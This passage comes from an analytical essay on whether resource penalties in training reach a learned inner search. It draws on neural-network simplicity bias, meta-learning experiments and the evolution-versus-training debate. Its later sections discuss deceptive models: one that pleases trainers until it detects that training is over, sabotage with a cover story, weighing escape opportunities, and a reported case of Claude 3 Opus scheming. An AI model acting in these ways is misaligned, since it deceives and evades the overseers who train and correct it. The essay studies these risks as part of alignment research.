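Neural networks also favour simple solutions when there is no cost penalty. Suppose seven switches control a lamp. The switches have 2^7 = 128 settings, and a rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each setting. There are 2^128 possible rules, or about 3 × 10^38. A few are simple, such as "the lamp is on whenever the first switch is on", but nearly all are irregular lists of 128 on/off values that can't be shortened much.

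Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, filled networks with random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule of this kind each one computed. The probability of a rule fell exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how much a compression method could shrink the rule's list of answers. Some rules appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if every rule had been equally likely. Even in a version of the network with an unusually weak bias toward simple rules, the simplest rules were about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule.

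A simple rule usually constrains the weights less than a complicated one, so more random settings of the weights produce it. This resembles the explanation for the bias toward simplicity in Solomonoff's coin tosses and in mutation. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already found this bias in a common type of network and argued that it helps explain why large networks predict well. But the bias of those networks is hard to change, so some other property could explain the good predictions.

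Mingard and colleagues used a different type of network, in which larger random starting weights weaken the bias toward simple rules. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 settings until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2^64 rules fit the training answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased ones when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

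The strength of the bias matters so much because there are so many complex rules. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of rules, so the probability of each individual rule has to fall by about half per bit to keep complex rules from dominating. The strongly biased networks show almost exactly this decline. In the weakly biased ones, complex rules dominate because there are so many of them, although any particular complex rule is still very unlikely.

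None of this comes from a speed penalty, because a ten-layer network takes the same number of steps to compute a simple rule as a complex one. If brains have a similar bias, people could learn simple rules more readily even without natural selection ever having penalised slow thinking. The human preference for simplicity would then be weak evidence for step 3, because it could have arisen without any penalty for the inner search to ignore.

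The bias also acts at a different level in people than in AI systems. In a network like Mingard's, it influences which function training finds, but doesn't determine how a trained network that runs its own search would rank the candidates. Evolution produced people's ability to learn during their lifetimes, so a bias in that learning would be part of what evolution produced. Carlsmith mentions Mingard's finding as a possible reason why gradient descent favours simple algorithms even before it starts to optimise for reward, but has not investigated it in depth. Carlsmith finds it a more compelling reason that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other tasks.

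A large network can compute a simple function. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data. A penalty on connections would have favoured the small network, while the built-in bias towards simple functions can act even in a very large one.

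Simple functions can also be the wrong ones. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem engineers have long failed to solve probably relies on superficial features. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The paper therefore recommends a prior against very simple solutions to hard problems.

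### Learners that pay for their own description

The closest thing to a test of step 3 is a study of networks that themselves learn. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict which of two options was better. In the version they gave to people, two aliens competed in a sport, and each had four numbers that helped to predict the winner. People got feedback after each contest. The importance of each number stayed the same for ten contests and then changed.

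The network was trained on many such sets of contests. After that its weights stayed fixed, and it learned about a new set only through changes in its internal activity, by estimating how much each alien's numbers mattered. Training here is like natural selection, and learning within the ten contests is like learning in a lifetime. Binz and colleagues penalized some networks for the number of bits needed to describe the learner, and trained others without the penalty for comparison.

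Suppose alien X has the numbers 3, 2, 2 and 2, and alien Y has 4, 1, 1 and 1. Someone who looks only at the first number picks Y, while someone who adds up all four picks X, by 9 to 7. The charged networks learned one or the other of these rules, depending on what the environment told them:

| What the learner could rely on | Networks charged for description length | Networks with no charge | People |
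|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers came in order of importance | Used only the first number | Leaned towards the first number, then often combined several | 23 of 28 fitted the one-number rule best |
| Higher numbers always helped | Gave all four equal weight | Leaned towards equal weights, then often varied them | All 24 fitted equal weights best |
| Neither | Weighted the numbers individually | Weighted the numbers individually | 22 of 27 fitted the charged learner best |

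The people in the last row saw only two numbers per alien, because many had done little better than chance with four.

In this set-up, the outer process's penalty on description length did carry over to what the learner found. This is the opposite of what step 3 says can happen, though the penalty was on length rather than time. The penalized networks also had no general bias toward simple rules, since they used individual weights when the environment offered no good shortcut. In some environments, a learner with few bits may be unable to form more complicated rules, which is different from understanding two explanations and judging the shorter one to be better, as people do.

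In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) applied the same kind of penalty to learners that explore unfamiliar options. Learners with a shorter description behaved more like patients with brain lesions, and allowing a longer description reproduced changes seen during adolescence. The limit therefore seems to capture something about people, but Binz and colleagues leave open whether the strategies came from evolution or experience. The students in their experiment did not improve from one set of contests to the next, which suggests only that they had acquired the strategies beforehand.

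A learner can also come to prefer simple answers without a cost penalty, as the networks trained on Piasini's shapes did. According to *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a network trained on many problems learns from those problems which functions are likely.

### Charging for time

The equal-weights rule shows how penalties on length and time can differ. It is short to write down, because all four numbers share one weight, but using it means reading and adding all four. The one-number rule is just as short and takes fewer steps.

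Lieder and colleagues penalized time in a resource-rational model that builds strategies out of small mental operations. According to Binz and colleagues, the model produced guessing, relying on the single best reason, and a new strategy that combined the single best reason with stopping once an option is good enough. They add that such models easily produce one-reason rules but have trouble producing rules that weight all reasons equally.

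Yet an equal-weights rule best fitted the choices of all 24 students in the second experiment, so they weren't just minimising the number of steps. They knew that every number helped but not which one mattered most, so they had a good reason to do the extra adding. Their choices show that people will make an effort to be accurate, but leave open whether they would use a slow rule just because it is short.

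The students' response times make it even harder to separate the two. In all three experiments, people whose choices resembled those of a more heavily penalized learner also tended to answer faster, with rank correlations of about 0.4. In people, shorter descriptions seem to go with quicker decisions. A standard network takes a fixed number of steps, so a shorter description doesn't make it faster.

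*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* applied a similar approach to gambles, treating thought as a series of separate operations, and tested the predictions on more than 2,300 people. Work of this kind can show that a strategy penalized for each step will take fewer steps. Step 3 is about a mind that is penalized for thinking while it looks for an explanation to use later. The strategies in these models only choose an option, so they produce no explanation whose length or speed could be measured. The networks of Clune, Kouvaris, Shuvaev and Binz and their colleagues were penalized only for structure or description, so they don't show whether a penalty on time would affect that explanation either.

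## What the human case can show about learned optimizers

Suppose the first three steps of the argument hold, and people accept short explanations even when these take longer to use. Step 4 applies this to AI training. How much the human case supports that step depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

The weakest conclusion is that a penalty on resource use can fail to carry over to what an inner search selects for. One clear case is enough to show this, and it needn't come from evolution. Ivan Vendrov points out in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that people write programs to be short, because a programmer's time is usually worth far more than a computer's. Suppose a programmer in a hurry needs the fortieth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this definition directly takes only a line or two, but it calls itself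 hundreds of millions of times. A slightly longer program that stores the last two numbers needs about forty additions. An employer who penalised only the programmer's time could easily get the slow program.

A single case is weak evidence for the stronger conclusion that the penalty usually fails to get through. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate is 50%, and one observed failure raises it to 67%. If we are only 60% sure that the human case was a failure, the expected rate rises to just 53%. Given the evidence on brain energy and ease of processing, 60% may well be too high.

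That calculation also assumes that the human case is typical of the cases we care about. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, defends the comparison by saying that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation loop that produced an inner general intelligence. That is a good reason to study the human case, but it doesn't show that the case is typical.

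The strongest conclusion would be that a learned optimizer will tend to be deceptive or to find deceptive programs. This requires a further claim about goals, which does not follow from a preference for simple explanations.

### Evolution or learning within a lifetime

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates the usual comparison between evolution and training with a network that plays Pac-Man. The network's inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, while an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, edits the inner one to make it play better. Natural selection likewise edited the algorithm that brains run. But a brain also edits itself as it learns, so there are two ways to match the human case with a trained network.

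| Part of the argument | Human case, if training is like evolution | Human case, if training is like a lifetime | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection | The brain's own learning | Gradient descent |
| What it adjusts | Genes | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Inner search | A person's learning and thinking | Thinking with what the person has already learned | Any search the model runs while answering |
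| Penalty on cost | Hunger and missed deadlines | Felt effort and lost time | A cap on computation, or a charge for long answers |

In the second matching, natural selection corresponds to the engineers who design the network and its learning rule.

Alignment writers have argued publicly since at least 2023 about whether gradient descent is better compared to evolution or to human learning. The dispute continued after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they use human evolution to show that a system's goals need not match what its training selected for. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that gradient descent has more in common with human learning, because both act directly on the connections that determine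 behaviour. Evolution, they argue, is more like training a procedure that then trains a network, so it isn't surprising that its results are hard to predict. By contrast, someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

A comment under *The evolution argument sucks* also prefers the lifetime comparison, but considers it less informative than experiments on language models themselves.

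Biologists and psychologists disagree about how much of the human mind comes from learning. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He adds that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role. If those three are right, selection could have built a preference for simplicity into the brain fairly directly, and evolution would be a better match for training.

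In the lifetime matching, step 3 has to be shown for a different penalty, the effort people feel, which is much stronger than the fraction of a kilocalorie that an hour's thought uses. Kool's card players learned to avoid the harder deck, so the penalty affected their choices. The psychological experiments have not settled whether it also affects which explanations people judge to be better. The human case is therefore no clearer in this matching, although the penalty is more likely to be strong enough to matter.

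### Pope's objection and the reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues in detail against treating training as evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its alignment does not keep up. People who predict it often cite the sudden growth of human abilities.

Pope argues that evolution selected a learning process and not what the process learned. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes a single step, but they are lost when the person dies. Human abilities grew so quickly because culture began to preserve some of this learning. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

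AI developers have no reason to copy this arrangement. They train one large model and keep what it learns, instead of discarding billions of steps of learning before each small change to the starting point. Researchers have tried two-level training, but Pope cites one method whose inner level used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer level. He also cites a later study that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level's work.

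The same objection applies to explanations. Natural selection acted only on the genes for the kind of brain that makes diagnoses, never on the forager's diagnosis itself. Gradient descent, by contrast, responds to a particular answer by changing the weights that produced it.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that Pope's conclusion is far too strong. He reasons that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would have treated that as reassuring evidence about AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence in the other direction. Mowshowitz also disputes Pope's claim that developers would have to create an inner optimizer deliberately and give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer one. He argues that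 an accidental inner optimizer would be just as real and would only have to be better than the outer process at the relevant work.

Pope answers that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the observation more likely. The human leap in abilities was almost certain given how evolution works, whether or not AI training will produce a similar leap.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would prefer simple explanations if penalties on resource use generally fail to reach inner searches. If penalties generally do reach them, suppose the chance is still 60%, because accuracy, schooling or a small genome could produce the same preference. Someone who initially gave a 50% chance that penalties generally fail should raise it to 60% after observing the human preference. If both chances were 90%, the observation would make no difference. Mowshowitz is right that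 the human case is evidence unless the two chances are exactly equal. Pope's objection is about how far apart they are, and the human preference has enough other possible explanations to keep them fairly close.

Pope's history is also open to dispute. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that many animals pass on information without genes, for example through imitation, hormones before birth or the dams that beavers leave behind. Since so many ways of doing this have evolved, it would be surprising if such a large gain had gone unused until humans appeared.

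### Genes and weights

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that natural selection "favors simple solutions much more sharply than does gradient descent". This difference matters a great deal for step 4. They reason that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into the genome, at a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of billions or trillions of weights would affect the model's predictions.

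Even prominent defenders of the evolution comparison don't expect the pressure towards simplicity to carry over at full strength. Some pressure remains, because neural networks have their own bias towards simple functions. But if the human preference for simple explanations came from the small size of the genome, it would be a poor guide to a system without that limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a difference that could make evolution better at finding new kinds of inner search. Natural selection can try out different ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights within a fixed design.

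Gradient descent adjusts every weight, but it can only correct what affects the score, so a penalty won't necessarily reach the inner search. Similarly, the programmer's employer could read every line of the Fibonacci program and still not notice how slow it was if nobody timed it.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because developers can choose what affects the score, just as breeders choose their animals' environment and which behaviour to reward. The post acknowledges that breeders still have to wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent can target each weight, as learning in a brain does. But nobody can freely choose what a human brain finds rewarding, so comparing training to learning within a human lifetime leaves out developers' control over the score.

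On this view, the human case shows what can happen when nothing directly penalises slow explanations. A developer who wants a model to write fast programs, by contrast, can run each program and reward the fast ones.

### When thinking takes more computation

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, takes roughly 500 serial steps per token, because it has 126 layers with about four serial operations each. It takes the same number of steps whether the next token is easy or hard to predict, so there is no equivalent of hunger pushing it to compute less.

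Slow thinking can still reduce the model's reward if it takes up steps that the task needs. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks whether the speed prior is really a prior, since slowness seems to count against a way of thinking only when it lowers reward. If a task needs 450 of the 500 steps, the model can spend the other 50 on anything without penalty. If the task needs all 500, any extra reasoning makes the answer worse. This step limit resembles the forager's deadline more than the forager's need for food.

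Reasoning models changed this. They generate their reasoning as text and use it as input for later steps, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to a million serial steps. Longer reasoning takes more computation, and a developer can penalize every token. Such a penalty is much closer to the one natural selection put on energy use.

But a penalty per token also penalises length. A model penalised for each token in its answer has a reason to write the short, slow Fibonacci program instead of the longer, fast one. If nobody times the program, the model will learn to limit its own thinking and ignore how long its results take to run, which is the pattern attributed to people in step 2. The developer would have produced this pattern by penalising search and description length but not use. If the model had to carry out the program's steps itself, in text, the penalty would apply to use as well.

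How a model judges its own ideas also matters more when it reasons at length. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, criticises Pope for concentrating on how people pass on ideas and leaving out how they select them and build on the best. In some fields, an outside check can select ideas. A computer program can verify a formal proof, for example, whether or not the proof is elegant. But people developed mathematics without such programs, by relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. A model that works on law or military strategy would need something similar, and a preference for simple explanations could be part of it.

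It would be hard to tell where a language model's preference for simple explanations came from. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a good deal of praise for such explanations. If a model diagnosed Tritchet's syndrome instead of two separate diseases, it might just be imitating people. It would be more informative to compare the rules chosen by two copies of a model, only one of which was penalized during training for the amount of reasoning it did.

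### Whether training produces an inner search

Step 4 also assumes that training produces an inner search. Hubinger and colleagues thought it might, because a search is a compressed policy. A model that stores a goal and a method for pursuing it doesn't need to store what to do in every situation.

Vendrov objects that this shortens the description but uses more computation. If a network has 50 serial steps, it can't use the steps that compare candidates to run a better policy. If judging a candidate takes five steps, the network can judge only ten one after another. It could judge many at once, but that would take up memory and parallel computation that other parts of the policy could use. Vendrov argues that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to make comparing candidates worthwhile, except in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as navigating randomly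 generated mazes.

One commenter objects that a network needn't choose between searching and not searching, because they expect it to learn many heuristics and use them to search efficiently. Vendrov accepts that there is a continuum, but says that a network which takes five small steps from a very good starting point owes little of its success to search. Another commenter objects that networks are biased towards simple behaviours anyway. Vendrov replies that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that a low norm isn't the same as a short description.

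A third objection is to Vendrov's suggestion that humans search partly because evolution had to fit its instructions into the genome. A commenter doubts that this constraint matters so much, since search is useful in its own right and a bundle of heuristics would not invent the steam engine without a very long process of trial and error. Vendrov answers that humans succeed mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge, not because individuals are especially good at searching.

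Vendrov's argument is fairly convincing for a single pass through a network, where the amount of computation is fixed. It is much less convincing for a reasoning model that proposes a solution, finds a mistake in it and tries another. If the model compares enough candidates, it is searching even by Vendrov's definition. The human case is therefore most relevant to reasoning models, where developers can also see some of the search and penalize it.

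### Simple explanations and simple goals

A physicist can want a single equation for the whole universe and still have dozens of unrelated goals. Preferring simple explanations is different from having simple goals, and the argument that simplicity favours deceptive models is about goals.

The argument is roughly that a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to please its trainers for now, so a deceptive model can have a very simple goal. A model whose goal is what its trainers want has to represent their wishes, which may be more complicated. If training favours simple goals, it may therefore favour the deceptive model. But this argument concerns a preference for simplicity in the outer process, whereas the forager's preference is part of the inner search and selects a diagnosis, which has no goals and can't deceive anyone.

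An inner preference for simplicity could lead to deception if the search produced something with goals of its own. Hubinger's minimal-circuit argument is about such a search, and a present-day equivalent would be a model that designs or trains another AI agent. Most of what people search for, including nearly everything in the experiments on simplicity, has no goals of its own.

Human goals also only weakly support the idea that pressure towards simplicity produces simple, selfish goals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that selection made some people truly friendly because this was a simple way to make them look like good friends. In their account, the genome had no room for complete instructions for lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Pressure towards simplicity would then have made people more honest, whereas the argument about deceptive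 models is that it would make models less honest.

Both accounts can be right if simplicity depends on what a system can already do. For an ancestor who couldn't plan a long pretence, real affection may have been the easiest way to seem friendly. A model that already understands its trainers and its own training may need very little more to pretend. If so, the order in which a system acquires its abilities and goals matters more than a general preference for simplicity.

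*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares three kinds of motivation that could all earn a high reward in training. A model might seek reward itself or something close to it, seek reward as a means to gaining power for some later purpose, or have a collection of narrow drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. A single general goal may take fewer parameters than a collection of drives, so a preference for simplicity could favour either of the first two kinds over the third, but it would not distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. A preference for speed could favour the collection of drives, because a model can act on them without working out what would serve a goal.

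People look most like the third model. They like sweet food, care about their children and resent unfairness, without deriving these from one master goal. According to the same post, Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rarely schemed in general, but it did scheme for animal welfare in certain contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. These are hardly the simplest goals an AI could have.

Training can favour general motivations for reasons other than the length of their descriptions. A comment on *Physics of RL* (2026) describes a toy model in which training on varied tasks strengthens a general habit, such as thinking about reward, if learning in one task carries over to the others. Finding a model with one broad goal would therefore not show that training had favoured short descriptions.

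### Penalising both time and length

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a penalty on computation time could discourage deception. It compares three imaginary models. The honest one stores a description of what its trainers want, or something close to it, and acts on it. The simple deceiver stores only a simple goal of its own, so on every task it has to work out again that it should please the trainers and what would please them. The fast deceiver stores both its own goal and the description of what the trainers want, along with a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has factored a certain enormous number.

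The fast deceiver is both longer and slower than the honest model, so any mixture of the length and speed penalties favors the honest model. Between the honest model and the simple deceiver, the result depends on how many bits of length each step counts for. If the simple deceiver is 1,000 bits shorter but takes 200 more steps, the honest model has the lower total penalty when each step counts for more than 5 bits.

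The post argues that storing a fact is usually better than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong answers along the way. In chess programs, for example, a few years of human improvements to the heuristics can be worth an exponential increase in computing power. One worry is that a search might find a faster search, which might find a faster one still, so that working things out would take less and less computation. The author doubts this, partly because no example from nature or human development comes to mind. Yet Pope's figures describe something rather similar in the human case, which counts slightly against the proposed safeguard. Evolution produced brains that learn far faster than it does, and people then built computers that can search through chess positions far faster than brains can.

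The post recommends giving a model only a few steps per action at first, and more only if it can't do the task. A deceptive model needs the same skills as an honest one plus extra reasoning, so the honest model should succeed first. This wouldn't help if a model acquired a bad goal early in training, before it understood its situation, and then protected that goal. Memory that lasts between tasks would also weaken the method, because the model could spread the extra reasoning over many uses.

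One commenter thinks the extra reasoning might take almost no time in a capable model, because even an honest model has to work out what people want in each new situation. A customer service chatbot must notice that customers like politeness, whatever its ultimate goal. The author replies that the deceiver still has to work out why it should care what people want. This gives the honest model an advantage, but it could be tiny.

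### Ten steps against a million parameters

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much extra computation a deceptive model uses and how many parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. The ten steps the model needs to decide to play along take about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a million parameters, which is 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. The share of parameters saved would be a thousand times smaller than the share of computation used, so Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the extra reasoning matters more.

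The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them requires knowing how much each resource affects performance. If losing 0.1% of the steps hardly affected performance, the thousandfold difference would matter little. Carlsmith also warns that the estimate may not apply to a network that runs in loops, does the extra reasoning in parallel with the task or remembers its earlier decision. However, a deceptive model might need far more than ten steps, because it has to judge whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap. If it sabotages its work, it also needs a consistent cover story, just as a murderer has to invent an alibi and keep track of it when an innocent suspect could simply remember the night.

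Carlsmith mainly cautions that other factors could outweigh both effects. How much room a model gets for written reasoning, or when developers stop training it, could easily matter more than 0.1% of the computation or 0.0001% of the parameters.

We can't get the missing exchange rate from the human case, because nobody knows how natural selection traded useful DNA against energy or time. But the human case does offer a rough comparison for the size of the penalty. An hour of hard thought adds about 0.2% to the brain's daily energy use, which is close to Carlsmith's 0.1%, although the two figures describe very different processes. If people disregard how laborious an explanation is because the added energy never mattered much, the penalty for ten extra steps might likewise be too small to affect training. This is different from a strong penalty that fails to reach the inner search.

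Human lying is more direct evidence about deception than the human preference for simple explanations is. Carlsmith notes that human deception often succeeds, so the extra thinking it requires can't be prohibitive. Natural selection penalised slow and energy-hungry brains for millions of years and still produced people who lie. But it also rewarded lies that helped the liar survive or have children. Developers who penalise computation would presumably also try not to reward deception, so human lying does not show how well such a penalty would work when deception earns no extra reward in training.
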